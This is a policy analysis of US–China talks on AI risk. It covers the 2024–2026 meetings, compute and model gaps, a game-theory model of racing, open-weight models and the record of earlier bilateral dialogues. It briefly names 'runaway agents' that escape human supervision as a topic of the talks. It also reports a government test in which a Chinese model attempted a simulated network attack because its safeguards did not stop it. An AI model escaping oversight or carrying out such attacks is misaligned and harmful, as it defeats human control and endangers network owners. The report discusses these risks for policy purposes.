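# Whether Bilateral US–China Talks on AI Risk Are Worth Pursuing

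## What the talks are and who takes part

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Their governments began official talks about its dangers under President Joe Biden, let them lapse for about two years, and resumed them in 2026 under President Donald Trump. In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits. They also agreed on an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of a serious AI incident. The White House calls the AI Dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the Chinese text uses the ordinary name.

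So far, US and Chinese officials have held only two publicly confirmed sessions on AI, in Geneva in 2024 and in New York in 2026. The two presidents have also discussed AI at five of their own meetings.

### The risks on the table

Misuse by non-state groups means that criminals, terrorists or other private actors use a capable model to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would work out a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the most powerful models. The newsletter Geopolitechs reproduced the interview in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. This is the easiest risk to discuss because neither government gains when a criminal gang acquires such a model. But officials also use the word "misuse" about each other. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse'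 of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that the American side in Geneva complained of misuse of AI "including by the PRC", the People's Republic of China. The two governments' shared fear of criminals does not resolve that complaint.

An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when a faulty system disrupts a bank or a power grid. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In September 2026 the two sides were seeking common ground on runaway agents, AI systems that act on their own and escape supervision, according to the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制*, 2026). The line between an ordinary malfunction and a loss of control is still unsettled. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, argued in October (玉渊谭天, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*) that the governments must first agree on what counts as a major risk and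 which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel.

Military use covers AI in weapons, planning and command. Its narrowest and most serious part is the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi addressed in 2024. Bessent described a broader understanding between Trump and Xi in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

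The phrase "human control" can refer to military decisions or to runaway systems, and official statements do not always make clear which. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the same November meeting, reports that Xi asked that AI always remain under human control. The passage concerns safety risks in general and does not mention weapons.

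### Formats and dates

Diplomats classify such meetings by who attends. In Track 1, officials meet with officials. In Track 2, experts from universities, companies and research institutes meet without officials. Track 1.5 mixes the two groups, and the officials usually attend in a private capacity. Officials in a Track 1 meeting can commit their governments, but they speak from instructions. Outside experts cannot commit their governments, but they can speculate, concede a point or try out a proposal. US–China contacts on AI also take place unofficially. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed core participants in a Track 2 dialogue for its October article.

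Every event below belongs to Track 1.

- Woodside, near San Francisco, November 2023. Biden and Xi held a leaders' meeting, and the first official talks on AI grew out of it.
- Geneva, 14 May 2024. Officials held a closed session on AI alone. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side, with other ministries in support.
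- Lima, November 2024. Biden and Xi met during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- The gap, late 2024 to May 2026. After Trump returned to office, Washington remained lukewarm about AI safety talks, according to Geopolitechs, and the two governments dealt mainly with export controls on chips and computing power.
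- Beijing, 13–15 May 2026. Trump met Xi on a state visit, whose dates come from Fudan University (2026). On 19 May China's foreign ministry said that the leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI.
- New York, 20 September 2026. Vice Premier He Lifeng led for China and Bessent for the United States, with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. They discussed AI within a round of trade talks, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026).
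- Washington, 23–25 September 2026. Trump received Xi on a state visit, and the two agreed on the AI Dialogue and the incident channel. The Chinese announcement is Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).
- Shenzhen, 19 November 2026. Trump and Xi met for an hour on the sidelines of the APEC summit, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The Geneva session took place 28 months before the New York session, but the New York session has caused some confusion about which came first. On 24 September, He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round. This statement is correct as worded, because the Geneva session took place outside that mechanism. The headline of the Global Times report, *China,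 US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), omits the mechanism. Both governments appear to count New York as the opening session of the new AI Dialogue, since the Washington announcements refer to the "next" exchange.

The people running the talks also changed between Geneva and New York. Diplomats and national security staff ran the 2024 session. In 2026 He Lifeng and Bessent led the AI talks themselves, according to the state broadcaster's news service (央视新闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). A vice premier and a Treasury secretary have far easier access to their presidents than heads of department do. But the same two officials also negotiate over tariffs and export restrictions. When they and Greer spoke by video on 6 November, less than two weeks before Shenzhen, the Chinese side protested against new US trade restrictions. Xinhua's summary of the call, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with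 U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), does not mention AI, though it is short and the omission may mean little. Even so, these officials now have to divide their time between AI and trade.

### The November round and the Miami summit

Both governments promised another exchange soon after the Washington meeting. The White House wrote "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026". Bessent had already said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the AI Dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare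 methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but whether officials also held a separate session of the AI Dialogue is unknown. Neither Xinhua's readout (a government's own published summary of a closed meeting) nor the Reuters report on Bessent's remarks after the trip mentions one. On 24 November, a photo caption in a commentary on the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026) still listed the next dialogue as due in November, without reporting that it had happened.

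Officials may have met quietly, the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised round, or the session may have been delayed. The lack of an announcement is some evidence against a quiet meeting, because both governments published summaries of the Geneva session within a day and Xinhua reported the AI talks in New York at once. China's commerce ministry also announced during the Shenzhen summit that the Board of Trade, a new body for negotiating tariff cuts, had met by video on 13 November.

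If the November round consisted only of the presidents' conversation, it left the detailed work undone. Trump told NBC News that he and Xi considered guardrails "at a minimal level" a good thing. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump* in the Danish newspaper B.T. (2026). Yuyuan Tantian had listed definitions as the first item for November.

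Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the summit of the G20, the group of major economies, in Miami in mid-December. As early as July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported from unnamed sources that Washington had cut back the G20 agenda and saw the summit as a setting for the meeting. The known business is trade, as the two sides still have to complete their tariff cuts and decide what follows the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. No source says whether the AI Dialogue will also meet in Miami. Reuters lists no AI item for Miami, and the September announcements of the Dialogue give no date after November.

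### Talking, signing and trusting

Whether to talk, whether to sign and whether to trust are three separate questions, though people who argue about these talks often treat them as one. Talking means sending officials to a meeting to exchange views. Signing means accepting a written commitment. Trusting means dropping a precaution, or holding back a response, because the other government has given its word.

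The two governments talked in Geneva but signed nothing. They issued separate readouts and, as Geopolitechs observed, produced no joint statement, joint project or set of rules. The Washington summit in September 2026 went a little further, leading to parallel announcements but no signed agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing the AI Dialogue and the incident channel, and the Chinese text followed the next day.

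Signing does not require trust either. Rivals have signed arms control treaties because inspectors or satellites could catch a breach. Checking that a party keeps a commitment without relying on its word is called verification. Trust can matter even when nobody has signed anything. Suppose Beijing used the incident channel to report that a Chinese AI system had escaped its operators and was attacking foreign networks. Washington would have to decide within hours whether to believe that this was an accident.

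Separating the questions makes it easier to see what an objection applies to. In May 2026 Trump remarked that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor. That is a reason for caution about signing limits, and Trump went on talking. Bessent said in November, while presenting the AI Dialogue, that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, so he evidently regards distrust as compatible with talks. A critic who expects China to break its pledges has a reason not to rely on them, but can still want a working telephone line. The fear that American experts will give away secrets is different because it concerns the meeting itself.

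Some people expect trust to result from talks rather than precede them. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that the two governments might start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, so that early results build more mutual trust. Chen described AI and chip controls as harder subjects. By that reasoning, AI may be a poor place to start, even if it is a good subject for talks.

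### The decisions a government faces

A government considering such talks, whether in Washington, Beijing or elsewhere, has seven decisions to make. Their order matters because an early decision can make later ones pointless.

1. Need. Does the government face an AI risk that it cannot reduce well enough by acting alone or with its allies? A dangerous model that criminals obtain from the other country is a plausible case. Poor testing in its own laboratories is not.
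2. Expected yield. What could a meeting realistically produce? It might be a shared definition of a serious incident, a contact point that answers at night, or a better idea of how the other side tests its models.
3. Disclosure. What would its officials have to reveal in return? An honest account of how a laboratory tests a model can expose strategic information, meaning knowledge of capabilities, weaknesses or intentions that a rival could turn to its advantage.
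4. Publicity. Should the government announce the meeting, seek a joint statement, publish only its own readout, or keep quiet? Publicity puts pressure on both sides to deliver something, and it also rewards them for appearing to.
5. Reliance. Which of its own plans, if any, would it change on the strength of what the other side says, and what verification would it want first?
6. Venue. Should the subject go to a two-country channel, to a multilateral forum such as the United Nations, or to both? A two-country channel raises the further choice between a separate AI meeting and a place on the trade agenda.
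7. Evaluation. What result, by what date, would justify another round? Officials should write this down before the first meeting, since afterwards almost any outcome can pass for progress.

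## The case for direct talks between the two leading AI states

The most common argument for direct talks starts from the two countries' position in the technology. It has four premises:

- The United States and China hold most frontier models and most of the computing power behind them.
- An accident or an act of misuse in one country can harm the other.
- Only Washington can commit the United States, and only Beijing can commit China.
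- Some of the danger comes from one government misreading what the other intends.

This can be called the duopoly argument, after the economists' term for a market with two sellers. The premises about harm and misreading give the two governments a reason to talk. The premise about concentration is supposed to justify a meeting of two governments rather than twenty, and it is the easiest to check against figures.

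### How concentrated frontier AI is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in its collection of studies *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Other countries together hold the remaining 18% or so, more than China, but no single one of them rivaled China in May 2025. That month, Epoch AI ranked China second, with 15% of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters, and called the roles of Germany, Japan and France marginal.

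China's share of computing power is uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treated figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because data on the country's computing infrastructure are so opaque. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, a practice Epoch AI notes is generally legal. Even if China had twice the estimated amount of computing power, it would still be a distant second to the United States, which would have more than three times as much.

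The case for treating China as a peer rests on how closely its models follow American ones. On an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since tested two leading Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the June 2026 model matched an American one from December 2025, a lag of six months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be as long as nine months.

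Chinese estimates of the gap are lower. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put it at two to three months, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had fallen to about 3% after a DeepSeek release in September.

A gap in percentage points and a gap in months measure different things. When the best models have nearly solved a test, they all score close to 100%, so the percentage gap between them is small however much they differ in skill. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of high-school competition problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored about 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

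CAISI is part of the US government, and The Decoder suspects it of a political agenda. The news site points out that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap between US and Chinese models, while CAISI's show a widening one. Epoch AI's average lag is also seven months, so six to eight months seems the best estimate for the first half of 2026.

Developers outside the United States and China are further behind. Mistral Medium 3, a French model released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 142 for a DeepSeek model released the same month and 147 for OpenAI's o3, released in April. The United States and China also account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's calculation from Epoch AI's data up to August 2026. The two countries therefore lead in AI models, with China close behind the United States.

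### Harm across borders, authority and misreading

The best evidence that one country's model can endanger the other comes from hacking tests. In July 2026 two government institutes, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They gave the model a foothold in a simulated company network and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

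The simulated network had no active defenders, and a model that succeeds one time in ten poses a modest threat. But Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days, which would let anyone run it, including criminals who attack American targets.

Harm can also spread through trade. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who argue that a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing would hurt the world economy about as badly as the COVID pandemic did. If they are right, Washington has an interest in how well Chinese factories are defended. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but it measured whether the model complied and in how much detail,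 not whether the answers were correct.

The premise about authority is close to a truism, since no state can commit another. It shows that both countries must take part in any arrangement that binds them, but they could do so at a United Nations meeting. In a May 2026 essay, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, went further, arguing that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world to an effective framework. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises that essay and several others. It also reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports talks but insists that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers.

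The risk that one country will misread the other is the clearest reason for a two-country channel. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one side could take a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American who has taken part in a Track 2 dialogue with Xiao's centre for seven years, spoke of the danger of "sleepwalking" into a conflict. Their case is mostly reasoning and analogy with the Cold War, but it depends only on the suspicion between two armed rivals, not on how good either country's models are.

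### What talk can change: a two-player example

Two governments can share a danger and still gain nothing from talking about it. Whether talks help depends on what each government wants to do once it knows what the other will do. An example from game theory makes this precise.

Suppose each government chooses between care, which means testing models thoroughly and accepting some delay, and racing, which means releasing them as fast as possible. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. The numbers below are invented and show how well each country does, with the American result first.

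| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Both do best when both are careful, so neither has a reason to exploit a careful partner. But a country that is careful alone gets a payoff of 0.

Let *p* be the probability, in Washington's judgement, that China will be careful. Care then yields Washington 4*p* on average, while racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Care is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3, and the same calculation applies to Beijing. At a probability of 50%, for example, racing yields 2.5 and care yields 2, while at 80% racing yields 2.8 and care yields 3.2.

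Washington's interests are the same in both cases, and only its estimate of China's behaviour differs. Talks can change that estimate, but a promise alone should not change it much. A government that intends to race still gains if its rival is careful (3 instead of 2), so it would also promise to be careful. Better evidence would be something a racing government would struggle to produce, such as a detailed account of its testing procedures or a record of prompt, accurate warnings on the incident channel.

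If racing against a careful rival yields 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff from racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that China is careful. This is more than the 4*p* from being careful at every probability. Even if Washington were certain that China would be careful, it would get 5 by racing and 4 by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and talk alone doesn't change either side's best choice. The two governments would have to change the payoffs, for example by making cheating detectable and penalizing it.

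If racing against a careful rival yields *T*, care is the better choice only when *p*, the probability that the rival is careful, exceeds 2/(6 − *T*). This threshold rises from 67% when *T* is 3 to 80% when *T* is 3.5 and 100% when *T* is 4. The example is much simplified, since the real countries are unequal and choose repeatedly. But it shows the need to ask, for each risk, how much a government would gain by racing while the other held back.

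An accident mistaken for an attack looks most like the assurance game, because neither government gains from a confrontation over a malfunction and each would rather hear the truth quickly. However, a government that had launched a real attack would also want to call it an accident.

The incentives to cooperate against criminal misuse are mixed. Both governments want to keep powerful models away from gangs and terrorists, and most protective measures require little sacrifice. Limiting the publication of capable models requires more, because free distribution wins users. China Daily reported that a DeepSeek model was the most used in the month to early October on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. A Chinese company that held back while American rivals kept publishing could lose that position, so *T* may well be above 4 here.

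The size of a developer's lead determines how much of it testing before release would use up. A developer seven months ahead can spend six weeks on extra tests and keep most of its advantage. If the lead is only two or three months, as Zhang Yaqin believes, the same six weeks use up about half of it. People who disagree about the model gap therefore also disagree about the incentives the two countries face.

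Military advantage fits the prisoner's dilemma best. A government that expects a decisive edge from being first has little reason to slow down, even if it is sure its rival will. Trump seems to see guardrails in general this way. According to a November report in The Straits Times, when he agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

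### Who supports talks, and who doubts them

Bessent made the official American case for talks on 10 November 2026, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the AI Dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Edelman says his own dialogue rests on a similar mutual interest, without mutual trust.

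Three senators interviewed by Semafor in May 2026 did not split neatly by party on whether to hold talks. James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, supported them and called the two countries "the two innovators there". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details first. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, saw the countries as "more competing than cooperating", doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected the talks to involve theft of intellectual property. If he is right about the theft, a meeting would itself do harm, which the example above leaves out.

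MacCarthy and Schonander cite a "growing chorus" of journalists, researchers and former diplomats who wanted AI on the agenda for the Beijing summit. Most asked for fairly little. Kyle Chan of Brookings, for instance, proposed official communication channels, non-binding safety guidelines and limited sharing of information about incidents.

The Chinese proposals are similar in scale. Xiao Qian considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends narrow subjects with clearly shared risks, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and agreed terminology. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would start from the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, add more detailed controls, and extend it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia. Cai says that China would not accept being drawn into risk assessments or compliance rules that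 the United States had defined alone. These scholars do not speak for Beijing, but on this evidence the American and Chinese supporters of talks want much the same first steps and differ more over who should write the rules.

### Does the leader need to talk?

One argument against talks is that the United States is ahead in AI and might do better to protect its lead through controls on chip exports. On this view, talks are a distraction or an opening for Beijing to ask for chips. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to remain far behind until at least 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping the controls tight. It calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028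 or 2029.

In May, Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead" (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). That explains why talks are safe for the leader, but not why they are useful. A stronger argument for talks is that a lead does not protect anyone from a dangerous model built by the country behind. Kimi K3 was well behind the American frontier when it completed the simulated attack, and the network would have been no safer if American models had been further ahead. A country rushing to catch up may also take more risks than the leader.

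The United States can hold talks with China without signing limits on AI, and can keep its export controls in place during them. The American lead is a reason against signing limits, because a leader gives up more than a follower when both slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead.

### Do governments know enough?

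Companies build frontier AI, and much of what matters about a model is known only to the people who trained it. Edelman stresses that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a private-sector invention that no state monopolizes. He also points out that companies are usually not invited to intergovernmental talks. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. China has more developers to keep track of. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier champions and a changing group of dozens in China.

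Companies cannot promise how a government will react to an incident, and governments have some power over what companies release. China has regulated generative AI since 2023. Bessent said in May that the US government was consulting Google and OpenAI about when to release their next models. Governments have also built up some expertise. To assess GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers.

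The objection is therefore a good reason to change who attends. A vice premier and a Treasury secretary can't compare methods for testing a model, so MacCarthy and Schonander want government technical experts to hold the talks. China has dozens of AI developers, and Washington also needs to know whether Beijing's officials can speak for all of them or only for the best known.

### Open-weight models

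An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run and modify it. CAISI warns that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust. Neither government can recall a model once its parameters are published. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten for earlier models. If Washington and Beijing agreed to guard only their closed models, open-weight models with comparable abilities would be available within a few months.

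This is the most serious objection, because it limits how long any agreement between two governments can keep a capability from spreading. But the strongest open-weight model in both institutes' tests in June was Chinese, so Beijing is the government best placed to influence what is released next. American officials can do some good by asking about safeguards before a model is published. A delay of several months also helps defenders, who can use the time to fix the weaknesses that closed models have revealed.

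Beijing may well decline to restrict its developers. Cai warns against using AI security to justify treating open-source models as a security matter, and Chinese companies have gained users worldwide by publishing such models. The talks could more plausibly produce common tests for models before publication than a ban on publishing them.

### The countries that control chip inputs

The duopoly argument also leaves out the states that supply the hardware. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026). South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix supply much of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Japanese companies provide other essential equipment and materials.

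China's AI chips depend heavily on foreign suppliers. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese governments therefore have more direct influence over the growth of Chinese computing power than any meeting with Beijing is likely to have. Members of Congress evidently agree. The proposed MATCH Act, which a House committee had advanced by May, would align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment.

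The chip suppliers have influence only over chips that China has yet to buy or make. They cannot withdraw a model that a Chinese company has already trained. If that model attacks a foreign network, they cannot find out why or say whether Beijing ordered the attack. China also trains models within about half a year of the frontier with roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so scarce chips have not kept it out of the field. The two governments can address accidents, misuse and misread intentions without the suppliers, but talks on limiting computing power would have to include more states, because the suppliers would have to enforce much of any agreement.

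### When the premise would no longer hold

Frontier AI could stop being concentrated in two countries. The thresholds below are matters of judgement, but a government can check each about once a year.

- Developers in another country release two models in a row that trail the American frontier by seven months or less. That is the average Chinese lag, and a country that matched it would have the same claim to a seat as China has now.
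- The Chinese lag passes 14 months, the widest since 2023, and stays there for a year. The United States would then be a lone leader, and the argument for singling out China would rest mainly on misreading.
- Another country overtakes China's share of AI computing power. Nobody should expect this soon: Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China around 15% in 2031, all of Europe around 5%, and the rest of the world outside the United States around 11%.
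- The lag between closed and open-weight models shrinks from about four months to a few weeks. Officials would then have almost no time to act on a shared warning before the capability was available everywhere.

These tests require comparable figures. Epoch AI's figures for China of 15% in May 2025 and about 10% in October 2026 don't establish a decline, because the first covers clusters in operation and the second covers chips delivered since 2022. The premise about misreading would hold under all four changes, because two nuclear-armed rivals can mistake a malfunction for an attack regardless of who builds the best models.

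## What earlier US–China dialogues delivered

The case for direct talks depends on whether meetings between Washington and Beijing can produce something useful. Two official sessions on AI are too few to test that, but the two governments have also talked about trade, military safety, nuclear weapons and drugs, in some cases for decades. The record of those talks shows what the governments sought, what they got, and whether each channel still worked when relations worsened.

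### The Strategic and Economic Dialogue

Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao created the Strategic Economic Dialogue in September 2006. They wanted a senior forum to cover the whole economic relationship and build trust by showing progress on immediate problems, according to Project Syndicate's *The Benefits of US-China Strategic Economic Dialogue*. In April 2009 Hu and President Barack Obama replaced it with the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED), which added foreign policy and security. The S&ED met once a year until 2016.

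The dialogue produced many promises, but it is hard to tell whether they were kept. *U.S.-China Trade* (2014), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, lists 114 Chinese commitments on trade and investment from 2007 to 2013. Only 18% specified a timeframe, though Treasury officials told GAO that both sides generally assumed a year. US agencies kept no single record of whether China had carried out the commitments. GAO checked the US government's public reports for ten software commitments from the Strategic and Economic Dialogue and a parallel trade commission, but could not determine the status of most of them.

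China's bid to join the World Trade Organization's agreement on government purchasing shows that China could keep its dated promises without giving the United States what it wanted. In May 2010 China promised a revised offer by July, and delivered it. It later promised and delivered two more. US trade officials found fault with each offer, partly because China had left out too many state-owned enterprises, and China was still outside the agreement when GAO reported in 2014.

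A later audit, *Lessons Learned from the U.S.-China S&ED* (2021), is much more favourable. Researchers from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy and the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace organisation, followed up almost 1,000 promises that Washington and Beijing had exchanged from 2010 to 2016. Daniel Jasper of the Friends said that China had kept "the vast majority" of its commitments. The researchers credit the dialogue with progress in areas including Ebola, wildlife trafficking and nuclear waste disposal. But both organisations favour engagement with China, and their announcement gives no compliance rate. It also does not separate hard promises from easy ones, such as a promise to hold a workshop, which a government can keep without changing anything else.

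The two countries also disagreed about how to judge the dialogue. A commentary in China Daily (2010) argued against measuring it simply by the agreements or concessions it produced. It conceded that the latest round had not centred on the exchange rate, one of the subjects American sceptics wanted to press. The argument has some merit, since some benefits of talking are hard to count, but it is hard to tell whether a dialogue has failed without judging its results.

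### Maritime consultations and the 2001 collision

In 1994 an American aircraft carrier, the Kitty Hawk, and a Chinese nuclear submarine confronted each other in the Yellow Sea for three days. Afterwards a US military official in Beijing received a warning that next time China's orders would be to shoot to kill. Los Angeles Times' *Encounters Routine for U.S. Patrol Missions* traces the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 to that encounter, while The Diplomat's *US and China Conclude Annual Military Safety Talks in Hawaii* (2017) puts more weight on the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* quotes the agreement's stated aim as "a stable channel for consultations" on naval and air activity. The agreement committed the two sides to further talks but contained no rules of conduct.

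The 1998 agreement faced its first serious test in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days while the governments argued over the cause, whether Washington should apologise and whether China had the right to inspect the plane, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, concluded that the agreement appeared to have done nothing to prevent or resolve the incident.

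The agreement's narrow scope was part of the trouble. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that it mostly covered warships and not patrol aircraft. The AI incident channel could have the same weakness until the governments settle which incidents it covers.

The consultations eventually produced rules, first for ships and then for aircraft, in a memorandum the two sides reached in 2014, 16 years after the agreement and 13 years after the collision. Rules and consultations also do little when one side wants a confrontation. In March 2009 Chinese vessels harassed an American surveillance ship, the Impeccable, and Griffiths notes that the trawlers among them seemed to be under official direction.

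### The defence hotline

A 2008 agreement set up a hotline between the two defence establishments. One capital requests a call or video conference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to the Associated Press article *It just rang* (2023). Kristen Gunness, who was advising the US Navy's chief during the Impeccable incident, recalled that the hotline "just rang" and "no one answered." The two militaries spoke roughly 24 hours later.

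On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was spying, and Beijing said it was collecting weather data. Within hours Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. According to The Washington Times (2023), China's defence ministry said Washington had used force and so had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for an exchange.

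The hotline equipment worked. David Sedney, who negotiated the hotline for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When anything sensitive came up, they promised to check with their leaders, and nothing followed. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund attributed this to a basic difference over what such lines are for. Chinese decisions go through slow consultation among political leaders, so two generals cannot improvise. Chinese leaders also suspect that Americans want a hotline to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation.

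Both explanations suggest that better equipment would not help. Someone in Beijing would need advance permission to answer a hostile or embarrassing call. In September 2026 the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement gave few details.

### The suspensions of August 2022

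After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cut eight channels with the United States in a single announcement, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled talks between regional commanders, talks on defence policy and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. It suspended climate talks and cooperation on deporting illegal immigrants, legal assistance, transnational crime and narcotics.

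None of the suspended talks had caused the quarrel. Beijing seems to have chosen subjects that it thought Washington would want to keep discussing. It did not suspend any economic channel, and it kept contact between the leaders open. Biden and Xi met three months later and announced that a range of dialogues would resume. In February 2023, NPR's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023) reported that some of the other channels had restarted but defence talks had not. The two presidents did not agree to restore military contacts until they met at Woodside in November 2023.

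This is modestly good news for the AI Dialogue, because the two countries' chief economic negotiators run it. In 2022, a defence channel would have been among the first that Beijing cut. But one episode is weak evidence of a pattern, and Beijing may choose differently over AI.

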